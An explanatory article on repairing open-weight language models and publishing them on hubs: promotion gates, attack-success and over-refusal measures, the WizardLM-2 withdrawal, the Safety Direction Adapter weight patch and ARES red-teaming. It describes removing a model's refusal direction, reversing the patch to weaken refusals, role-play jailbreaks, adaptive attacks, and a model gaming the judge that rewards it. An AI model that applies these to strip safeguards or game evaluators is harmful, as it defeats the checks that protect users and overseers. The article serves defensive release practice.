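# Releasing repaired AI models on public hubs: tests before publication, versions and rollback

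## What it means to repair a model and publish it

A large language model turns a user's words into numbers, puts them through billions of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets these weights, which largely determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an "open-weight" model as one whose weights are freely available for download. People get such models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download model files.

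Repairing a model means changing its weights to correct unsafe or unwanted behaviour. Repairing and publishing a model is harder than patching ordinary software because fixing one behaviour often changes others, and developers can't recall a file once other people have it.

Suppose a small company has published Wren-8B, an invented chat model with 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the files take up about 16 gigabytes. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, identified by its exact files. If the company trains the model for another hour and saves it again, it has a different checkpoint, even if the name on the web page stays the same. The artifact is the whole published package, which consists of the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a configuration file, a chat template (which marks where each speaker's turn begins) and documentation.

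Some weeks after release a user reports a fault. Asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, Wren-8B refuses. Asked for the same instructions as dialogue in a play, it supplies them. The company has a few ways to change the weights:

- Further training continues the original process on new examples, such as role-play requests paired with refusals.
- Weight editing calculates a change and writes it straight into the weights, without a training run.
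- An added adapter is a small extra set of weights that the company trains while leaving the original ones alone.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, repaired a published model, VibeThinker-3B, with an unusual form of further training. In each round they made 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scored the copies' answers to harmful and harmless requests, and moved the model's weights towards the noise used in the copies that scored well. They also pulled the weights back towards their starting values to preserve the model's existing abilities. The procedure used 30 different training prompts.

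Weight editing can also remove a model's safeguards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a publicly released copy of a model that lacked its "refusal direction", an internal pattern associated with refusing, in *TRACE*, a study of training against multi-turn attacks. If the company ships an adapter as a separate file, a downloader can run the model without it. The makers of Wren-8B train an adapter and merge it into the weights, which gives them a candidate, a repaired checkpoint that nobody has yet approved. The incumbent is the version on the hub that the candidate would replace.

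### What a repair gains and what it costs

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It is commonly tested with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) quotes one about the best way to steal a car in the video game GTA 4. Retained capability is how well the model still does ordinary work, such as mathematics, compared with before the repair.

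The company runs all three tests on both versions of Wren-8B. These figures are invented.

| Measure | Test | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 200 harmful role-play requests | 24 answered (12%) | 4 answered (2%) |
| Over-refusal | 250 harmless requests | 10 refused (4%) | 70 refused (28%) |
| Retained capability | 500 maths questions | 400 correct (80%) | 365 correct (73%) |

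The repair looks successful if judged only on attacks, but a novelist who uses Wren-8B to draft crime scenes would call it broken. The totals also understate the damage. If 8 of the 10 requests that the incumbent refused are among the candidate's 70, the candidate refuses 62 requests that the incumbent answered. Each of those is a regression, a case the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate does not. Any of the four attacks that still work is also a regression if it failed against the incumbent.

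Repairs that make a model safer can also make it refuse more harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested a repair on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They collected attack prompts that sometimes got a harmful answer, took the half that succeeded most often, paired each with a safe response the model itself had given, and trained adapters on the pairs. Attack success on one benchmark fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusal of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%, and refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. The same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts barely changed plain refusals, at 4.7%, which suggests that the attack examples caused the increase, rather than adapter training itself. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training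 data reduced plain refusals to 14.3%, but attack success rose again to 5.1%.

Other models also refuse more harmless prompts after safety tuning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the original. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the tuned versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

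Capability can decline even more. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of short, direct refusals. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they first had the model reword the training examples in its own style, safety reached 96.3% and reasoning accuracy was 48.7%. So making a model safer does not have to cause a heavy loss of capability; much depends on how the developer carries out the repair.

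A developer has to read the three measures together, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

### From candidate to derivative

The company should write down its rule for publishing a candidate before it sees the test results. This rule is called a promotion gate, a set of tests with stated thresholds that a candidate must pass before it becomes the published version. For Wren-8B, the company requires attack success of at most 5%, over-refusal of at most 8% and a score of at least 78% on the maths questions. The first candidate misses two of these thresholds. The second, whose training also included harmless requests that resemble attacks, meets all three. It answers 8 of the 200 attacks (4%), refuses 18 of the 250 harmless requests (7.2%) and gets 396 maths questions right (79.2%).

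| Step | What happens to Wren-8B | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The company changes the weights | Developer |
| Candidate | The company saves the new checkpoint and tests it in private | Developer |
| Promotion gate | The company compares the scores with its thresholds | Developer |
| Published version | The company uploads the artifact and makes the page public | Developer chooses the files; the hub hosts them and can remove them |
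| Downloads | Users copy the files to their own machines | Each downloader |
| Derivatives | Other people alter the files and often publish the result | Whoever makes each one |

Publishing a model on a hub takes only a few steps. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* tells developers to write a model card (the page that describes the model), check the documentation and code examples, and then switch the model's visibility to public. It recommends giving evaluation results and known limitations but doesn't include a safety test, so developers decide for themselves whether to run one before publishing. Developers who want some control over who gets the files can turn on gated access, which requires users to meet stated conditions before they download.

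After that, other people make the decisions. A derivative is a model that somebody makes from a published checkpoint by fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purpose), merging it with another model, compressing it or editing it in some other way. Within a week of the release, a hobbyist has uploaded a quantised copy of Wren-8B, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory, about 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Somebody else has merged Wren-8B with a storytelling model. Neither derivative has been through the company's gate, and the scores that got the second candidate through it were measured on different files.

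Hugging Face has fields for the base model and the new model's relation to it, such as "quantized", but relies on uploaders to fill them in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a system's capability, notes that other parties can retrain, combine, compress and redistribute a model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Some derivatives are made to undo safety training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models whose refusals have been removed.

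### What an item of safety evidence contains

Safety evidence means test results about a checkpoint's behaviour, together with the conditions that produced them. "Wren-8B has an attack success rate of 4%" is not yet usable evidence, because a stranger could neither repeat the test nor tell which files it describes. A usable item would contain:

- the exact checkpoint: the second candidate at 16-bit precision with the adapter merged in, under its commit identifier (the code the hub gives to one saved state of the files)
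- the prompts: the 200 role-play requests themselves, each sent as a single message, with no safety instruction added
- the sampling settings: temperature 0.8 (a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of words), one response per prompt, at most 2,000 tokens
- the judge: the person or program that labelled each response, with its version, its instructions and the rule for what counts as harmful
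- the scores: 8 successes in 200, next to the incumbent's 24 in 200 under the same conditions
- the date of the test

The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend more on the judge than on the model being tested. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three open-weight models, and scored the attack in several ways. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model judging by written criteria gave 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one of the models, they found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. This is evidence against the keyword score, but the study had no independent human labels, so it can't establish how accurate the 2.7% is.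 Model judges also make mistakes on individual cases. Li and colleagues reproduce one in which the judge recorded a successful attack although the response had declined to help with a threat.

Latif and colleagues used the same judge model to reward VibeThinker-3B during the repair and to score it afterwards. Part of the improvement could therefore come from VibeThinker-3B learning to produce what that particular judge scores highly. They leave open whether the gains would hold under an independent judge.

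Sampling settings matter because a model's response varies from one attempt to the next. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, p is 1%, and the chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. They also tested repeated sampling on Llama 2-7B, using 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, none of their judges counted a success. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests had at least one success according to the model judge. Some of the responses were incoherent, so the 50% figure is uncertain, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will refuse next time.

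Even the same checkpoint at the same temperature can give different rates of unsafe answers. When Latif and colleagues turned on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. They scored the visible reasoning separately, since it can contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal. They also reported how many responses had a final answer at all. A missing answer is not a refusal, and without this count a broken candidate that often produces nothing could look safe.

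The choice of prompts limits what a score can show. Li and colleagues note that models often refuse a harmful request and then comply when the user spreads the same goal over several messages. A score from 200 single messages is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in long conversations.

A promotion gate depends on comparing the candidate model with the incumbent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion about relative safety only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. For a repair, the practical lesson is to run both models through the same test again instead of comparing a new score with an old one from the model card.

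The sample entry for evaluation results in Hugging Face's checklist records a benchmark, a task, a value, a date and a source. It has no line for the judge, the sampling settings or the commit, so a developer has to record those elsewhere, such as in the model card.

### Serving a model and publishing one

Many people use AI models by sending text to a company's servers and getting a response, without having the model's files. If the makers of Wren-8B ran it that way, they could install the repaired checkpoint overnight and everyone would be using it by morning. If the repair turned out badly, they could do a rollback, which makes an earlier version the current one again.

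Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to a previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A developer can restore the older files on the hub for new visitors. It can also withdraw the model, as happened with WizardLM-2, but this removes only the files on the hub and not the copies people have already downloaded.

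The developer also cannot see what those copies are doing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes, such as fingerprints that help to trace a derivative to its source, or checks on publicly hosted derivatives, but states that indirect monitoring does not close the gap. To announce a repair, the developer can use a Hugging Face banner on the old model's page that links to the new version, but only people who return to the page will see it.

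One advantage of publishing a model is that users can keep running the exact checkpoint they tested, whereas a hosted service can change while customers are using it. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what providers of hosted models disclose, examines, among other questions, whether the model card names the exact version evaluated and whether the provider repeats the safety evaluation after an update. Both questions also apply to a repaired model on a hub.

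The choice between serving and publishing also affects where a fix has to go. A service could leave Wren-8B's weights alone and put a filter in front of the model to catch the role-play trick. Anyone who downloads the model can switch such a filter off, as Casper and colleagues point out, so a published fix has to be in the weights. Even then, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Repairing Wren-8B can still change how the model behaves for people who run the new files unmodified, and make the safeguard harder for everyone else to remove.

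## WizardLM-2: published without its safety test, then withdrawn

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published a family of chat models called WizardLM-2, took them down within hours, and explained that the team had missed a required safety test. By then other people had copied the files. The team had fine-tuned WizardLM-2 to make it more capable, not to repair a fault, but developers publish repaired models in the same way and could also miss a required test.

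### Release and removal

The team, part of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, announced three models on Monday 15 April through its Hugging Face account, WizardLM. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, has 141 billion weights and is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released the week before. The smallest, WizardLM-2 7B, came from an older Mistral model. The team uploaded both to Microsoft's own page on the hub and promised a 70-billion-weight model in the coming days.

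In their release announcement, the researchers reported scores for conversation quality and human preference, and called the 8x22B model the best open model in their internal tests on complex tasks. They gave no results for harmful output. They released the two uploaded models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files.

About 20 minutes after the weights disappeared, a user asked under the announcement whether they would come back. The team apologised and said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process, so it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing now required for all new models. Toxicity testing checks whether a model produces insults, threats, sexual content and similar material. The team said it was running the test and would re-release the models as soon as possible. It posted the same explanation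 on X on 16 April; Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the post.

alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a Hugging Face user's copy of the largest model, went up on the day of the apology. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the files in the few hours available and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. Android Authority found that even the WizardLM channel on Discord, a chat service, contained a link to a list of copies.

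The team's older models disappeared too. *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024), posted on GitHub on 26 April, lists places to get copies of some of them. It advises caution because ethanc8 had not checked the copies against the originals. With the originals gone, ordinary downloaders had nothing to check the copies against. A developer who withdraws a model can reduce this problem by leaving the files' digests online. A digest is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so anyone can use it to tell whether a copy has been altered.

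### A written rule and an enforced gate

Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every AI model before publication, according to an employee familiar with the process. The employee said the board tested whether a model could do harmful things, such as creating violent or disturbing content. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes this account from a report by The Information, a technology news site.

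Microsoft's own earlier description was narrower. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021. Frontier models that crossed capability thresholds agreed by the two companies went to the board before their first release. A research team's fine-tuned version of another company's model may not have met that description. Microsoft may have widened the rule in the following months. The team's remark about a "new release process" fits that reading, but one anonymous employee's account and one apology are not enough to confirm it.

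The 2023 paper also describes a second review, in which Microsoft examines a model as part of a finished product and engineers can add further safeguards and measure their effect. WizardLM-2 was published as a set of files with no product around it, so the check before the upload was the last one available.

Microsoft has not publicly explained who could upload to its Hugging Face page or what permission they needed. The researchers uploaded the files to an official Microsoft page without a test result, so whatever permission they needed did not require one. The testing rule worked only if the researchers knew about it and remembered it, and by their own account they hadn't kept up with the process.

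People can skip a test that is required only in writing, but an enforced gate prevents them from publishing until they have run it. In practice, whether the requirement is enforced depends on who holds the credentials for the public page.

Suppose the makers of Wren-8B put their promotion gate in the staff handbook, but every engineer has a password that can change the public page. Late on a Friday, while users are complaining about the role-play trick, an engineer uploads a repaired checkpoint. Everyone at the company agrees with the rule, but the engineer has mistakenly published the first candidate, which refused 28% of harmless requests.

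Suppose that engineers can save checkpoints only to a private store, and that a release program holds the only password for the public page. When an engineer asks it to publish a checkpoint, the program looks for a test record for those exact files and compares the scores with the thresholds. If the record is missing, perhaps because the engineer forgot the test, or if a score misses its threshold, the program returns an error message and leaves the public page unchanged.

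An enforced gate would probably have caught the WizardLM team's mistake, since the team was not trying to avoid the test. A gate offers less protection against deliberate evasion, because an engineer with access to the weights can upload them from a personal account. The WizardLM team also had its own Hugging Face account, separate from Microsoft's page. Managers can also overrule a gate. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarises a New Yorker investigation into an earlier case, in which Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the joint safety board. Microsoft first denied the test and later confirmed it. That case involved a hosted service, and the account is second-hand, but if it is right, the board's approval did not control access there either.

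Microsoft has since changed its procedures. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes pre-deployment reviews of every release of Phi, the company's family of small models. It also describes an internal workflow tool for the paperwork. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds that Microsoft strengthened its reviews before release. A workflow tool makes a forgotten step easier to notice, but it would have stopped the WizardLM-2 upload only if the upload had to go through it.

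### The test that OctoAI ran

The first published toxicity results came from OctoAI, which hosted open models for businesses. OctoAI had a reason to want good results, because it had started serving WizardLM-2 8x22B just before Microsoft withdrew it and had kept it online. It then asked Vijil, a company that sells model evaluations, to test the model.

Vijil sent 9,900 prompts in nine categories to WizardLM-2 and two comparison models. These were Mixtral-8x22B, the base model for WizardLM-2, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older and smaller chat model. Some prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations. Others came from human testers and a model built to write attacks. Vijil picked the most provocative prompts in each category and used a toxicity-detection model to judge the responses.

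The table gives the number of prompts each model failed, worked out from the pass rates that OctoAI published.

| Category | Prompts | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1,000 | 35 | 46 | 244 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 36 | 204 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 32 | 202 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 132 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 70 |
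| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 7 | 5 | 63 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts | 9,900 | 112 | 136 | 949 |

OctoAI combined the pass rates into an overall score for each model: 98.33 for WizardLM-2, 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 89.46 for Mixtral-8x22B. The score for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct appears to be wrong. The other two scores are plain averages of the pass rates in the nine categories, but the same calculation for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct gives 98.49, which would put it slightly ahead of WizardLM-2.

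A plain average also gives the 50 adversarial prompts as much weight as the 2,850 continuation prompts. If every prompt counts equally, as in the last row of the table, WizardLM-2 leads again, 98.9% to 98.6%. Since the order depends on how one combines the categories, it seems reasonable to conclude that the two chat models did about equally well.

Both did much better than Mixtral-8x22B, which failed about 950 prompts. That is some evidence that the team's fine-tuning had not made the model more offensive. But Mixtral-8x22B is easy to beat because it is a base model, a text predictor that has not yet been trained to act as a chat assistant. Mistral AI's own chat version of Mixtral-8x22B would have been a fairer comparison, but it came out on the day OctoAI published its results, too late to be included.

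The adversarial row matters most for a safety decision, but it is the weakest part of the test because it covers only 50 attacks. WizardLM-2 failed 2 of them and the other models failed none. Two failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 14%, and zero failures are compatible with a rate as high as 7%, so the test can't establish whether WizardLM-2 was easier to attack than the others.

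The test also measured a limited kind of harm. Most of its categories concern offensive language, so it could miss politely worded instructions for a burglary. Wren-8B's wifi fault would probably go undetected, since the dialogue in the play needn't insult or threaten anyone. OctoAI did not publish the sampling settings, the version of the judge or an identifier for the checkpoint, so another laboratory couldn't repeat the test exactly.

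OctoAI had a commercial interest in the results. It ended the post by inviting readers to try the model on its service, and the apparent error in the overall scores made that model look better against its closest rival. This doesn't make the pass rates false, and the company did publish the one row in which its hosted model came last. OctoAI also served WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and planned to keep switching that name to whichever fine-tuned version was best. A customer who used the name a month later might have got a model that Vijil had never tested.

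### What the withdrawal achieved

More than two years on, neither Microsoft nor the team appears to have published a toxicity result or re-released the models. About three months after the withdrawal, the team announced a paper on its methods that mentioned WizardLM-2, but it did not offer the weights. In June 2026 WizardLM, the account that had carried the announcement, had no public models. Ten of the older models did return on a separate page, WizardLM Team, where *WizardLM 13B V1.2* was still available in August 2026. Their return suggests that somebody decided against restoring WizardLM-2 in particular, but it doesn't show whether a bad test result was the reason.

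The copies are still in use. alpindale's was downloaded 9,808 times in one month in the summer of 2026. Its model card is the team's original text, which names Microsoft as the developer. The card doesn't include a toxicity result or mention the withdrawal, and the only hint of either is the word "re-upload" in a link to a copy of the 7B model. A visitor could easily mistake the copy for a normal Microsoft release.

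Other people have compressed the models or renamed them. Ollama, a program for running models on a home computer, added both sizes to its library in release *v0.1.32*. By 2026 their Ollama page showed more than 615,000 downloads. The 7B version stores its weights at about four bits each and takes up 4.1 gigabytes. OctoAI's results don't cover the 7B version, because Vijil tested only the 8x22B model. Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) is a commercial service that runs alpindale's copy at eight bits per weight, and *wiz lm 2* (2024) has the original model card under a different name.

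Withdrawing WizardLM-2 hardly limited access to it, because Microsoft removed only its own upload and a copy with almost the same name was on the same hub within about a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful about removal, arguing that when a hosting platform removes a model, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier even though copies survive elsewhere. For that barrier to work, the hub has to take down its copies too. Microsoft probably had little ground to ask for that, since the Apache licence irrevocably permits redistribution.

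The withdrawal ended Microsoft's own distribution of a model it had not tested. It may also have kept the 70B model private. The team had not yet uploaded that model, and it seems never to have been released; Ollama's page still describes it as "coming soon". But the removal also drew attention to the two models that others had already copied. OctoAI described Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed to be toxic. Microsoft also gave up the one page where it could have posted a warning or, later, a test result, which left the copies' model cards as the main source of information.

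If the makers of Wren-8B discovered that they had published a repaired checkpoint without testing it, they could make the incumbent the current version again, an option the WizardLM team lacked. But the incumbent has the role-play fault, which users already know how to exploit. The makers would have to choose quickly between that model and the untested one.

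## Safety Direction Adapter: patching fine-tuned models before release

A repair that takes minutes would help a developer who has to choose quickly between a faulty model and an untested one. It would also help a company that wants to use a stranger's fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can weaken the original model's safety training. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) propose a quick repair for fine-tuned models that needs no training run. They apply one patch to many models that share a base.

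Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. People stop a model from refusing requests by deleting its refusal direction. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, use similar mathematics to strengthen a safety direction.

### How the patch works

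The patch comes from the aligned base, the official chat model that the fine-tuned models descend from. Han and Takahashi feed this model about 6,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and record its internal numbers at the end of each prompt, before it writes a response. In each layer they average the numbers for the harmful prompts (μ_harm) and for the harmless ones (μ_benign), subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

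v = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

For a model with 1 to 2 billion weights, this takes one or two minutes on a single older data-centre GPU.

Each layer also has two matrices that write its results into the list of numbers. For each of these matrices, W, the patch is

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. Suppose W turns an input x into an output y = Wx. After the patch the output is y + λv(vᵀy). The number vᵀy measures how far the output points along v, so the patch multiplies that part by 1 + λ and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Han and Takahashi use λ = 0.2 for small models, which turns a component of 3.0 along v into 3.6. With λ = −1 the component disappears, so anyone who has the direction can use the same formula to weaken a model's refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their direction files only with a misuse review.

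The patch is small because ΔW is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 8,000 columns has 16 million entries, but its patch needs only 10,000 numbers.

An operator applies the patch by adding the stored ΔW to the matching matrix in the fine-tuned model. The effect only approximates the one described above, because fine-tuning has changed the model's own weights. The operator can also keep the patch as a separate adapter and detach it later, which suits a hosted service. A developer publishing on a hub would do better to merge the patch into the weights.

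Han and Takahashi tried six versions of the method, which differ in the prompts they use and the layers they change. Unless otherwise noted, the results below come from the version described here.

### Patch, measure, then ship or block

Han and Takahashi imagine an organisation that keeps a library with one patch for each family of models. Before releasing a fine-tuned checkpoint, the organisation looks up the checkpoint's base model, applies the matching patch, and scores the checkpoint with and without it. These scores can be used in a promotion gate, but Han and Takahashi set no thresholds, so the organisation uses its own policy to decide whether to ship or block the model.

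They consider the measurement essential for high-risk releases and want at least a safety comparison. They would accept an unmeasured patch only when the stakes are low, or as a stopgap until someone can do an audit.

Their survey of Hugging Face suggests that reading the model card is not enough. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters made from four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each card.

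| What the card documents | Cards with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| The task the model was fine-tuned for | 1,067 |
| The fine-tuning method | 1,060 |
| The training dataset | 362 |
| Safety-related aims or measures | 147 |
| All four | 65 |

Of the models collected, 147 (about 5%) have cards that mention safety. The share that describe a safeguard may be smaller, because the question covered any safety-related aim. For example, Han and Takahashi list one of the models they later tested as having a safety note because its card says its maker removed the refusals.

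A model card can give a misleading impression of safety. Aegis-SFT-DPO, one of the tested models, was trained on a content-safety dataset, according to its card, but it scored 14 points lower on safety than the official chat model. Vikhr-Instruct, which has no safety note, scored 6 points higher.

### Scores before and after the patch

Han and Takahashi chose 12 checkpoints by hand for the main test, eight from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B family and four from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B family. They favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had weakened the safeguards, so the results don't measure how much safety a typical model on the hub has lost.

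The study used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks, about 60% to compute directions and the rest for scoring. Three language models judged each response, and the majority verdict was used. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Average score | Llama: official chat model | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: patched | Qwen: official chat model | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
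| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Mean of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

In the Llama family, the patch more than made up for the average loss of safety, but it did not improve knowledge and reasoning, where fine-tuning had done the most damage. The fine-tuned Qwen models resisted harmful requests as well as the official model did on average, but they refused far more harmless ones. The patch strengthens refusal, so it made this over-refusal slightly worse. The mean still rose because the gains on harmful requests and cyber misuse outweighed the loss.

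Averages across models also hide failures. Han and Takahashi later patched eight larger models, four with 8 billion weights and four with 27 billion. With these included, the mean of the four scores fell for 7 of 20 models. In the 27-billion group, resistance to harmful requests rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6. The eight Llama models in the main test also include the base model, which had no chat training and had the most to gain from a safety patch. Without it, the average gain for the Llama models drops from 2.3 points to 1.8.

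The side effects depend heavily on how one computes the direction. Another of the six versions uses a single direction for every layer at λ = 1. On the Qwen models, it raised the cyber score by 26.8 points, to 86.8, but the score for answering harmless requests fell to 4.6. Anyone who looked only at the misuse scores would have picked this version, although it refused about 95% of the harmless prompts.

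The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Han and Takahashi had taken theirs from the over-refusal and capability benchmarks, so subtracting the average for those prompts pulled the direction away from the behaviour they wanted to keep. When they used ordinary instructions instead, Vikhr-Instruct gained 1.2 points on harmless requests rather than losing 4.8, and a Qwen model gained 4.5 rather than losing 4.2. However, the Qwen model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this on only two models, but it suggests that some of the loss on harmless requests is avoidable.

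Han and Takahashi also compared their patch with two earlier methods on the same Llama models. Their patch improved safety by 8.5 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 2.1. RESTA, which adds a much larger set of weight changes, improved safety by 5.9 points and the harmless-request score by 1.6, and it tied with their patch on the overall mean. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal numbers while it runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but lowered the harmless-request score by 13.8.

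All these differences are uncertain. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of responses, and relying on a single judge could turn the average safety gain for the small models into a loss. Han and Takahashi found responses that opened with a refusal but were labeled as successful attacks, and they had no human labels to check against. They treat the measured gains as indicating only the direction of the effect, not its size. The capability scores are also weak evidence, because the official Llama model scores only 16.9, which leaves little room for a drop.

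### Attacks that the test left out

The test used fixed prompts. Han and Takahashi did not try attacks that adapt to the patched model, and they name three:

- GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, using the target's responses as feedback.
- AutoDAN breeds jailbreak prompts, keeping and recombining the ones that work best.

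Safety Direction Adapter also assumes that attackers can reach the model only through a chat or tool interface. This fits a company that hosts the model, but on a public hub an attacker could subtract the patch, reverse it or fine-tune it away. The scores therefore apply only to people who run the published files unmodified.

Han and Takahashi put the same instructions before every prompt, including an order to refuse unsafe requests, which may have made the results better than they would be in ordinary use. Downloaders often run a model with different instructions or none, so a developer publishing a patched checkpoint would need to repeat the test under those conditions.

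### Repairs that train the model

Searching for attacks during the repair is slower than using a fixed list of prompts, but it can find faults the list would miss. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for chat models trained with a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The chat model learns to produce responses that score highly, so if the reward model gives a harmful response a good score, more training makes the chat model worse.

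ARES therefore attacks both the chat model and the reward model. A third model, with its refusals removed, writes each attack by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes a harmful response and a safe one. Liang and colleagues send the attack to the chat model and separately check whether the reward model prefers the harmful response to the safe one. Either model can fail alone, but the worst case is when both fail, because then nothing in training would correct the fault.

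When an attack works, ARES uses its ingredients more often. Each ingredient has a weight w, which sets its chance of selection, and a success changes it to

w′ = min(w × (1 + 0.2 × h/5 + 0.2 × min(r/40, 1)), 0.15)

Here h is the harm score from 0 to 5, and r is the score from the reward model. A fully harmful response with a reward of 40 or more raises the weight by 40%, so an ingredient at 5% goes to 7%. The cap of 0.15 prevents one successful trick from dominating the search at the expense of others. ARES then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

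Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the cases it got wrong, then use it to train the chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. In the reverse order, the faulty reward model would reinforce the same mistakes in the chat model. They mix in ordinary helpful examples and harmless requests that look suspicious to limit damage to other behaviour.

After the repair, the rate at which red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) found vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues expect that removing the rest would cause over-refusal. This may be because ARES builds attacks that resemble legitimate requests. In one example, a digital forensics expert wants a realistic faked video to show a jury how such evidence can deceive. A real expert might send almost the same message, so a model trained to refuse every request of this kind would refuse the expert too. A developer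 who insists on a rate of zero may therefore get a less useful model. It would be more sensible to report the attacks that still work, together with the same model's over-refusal rate.

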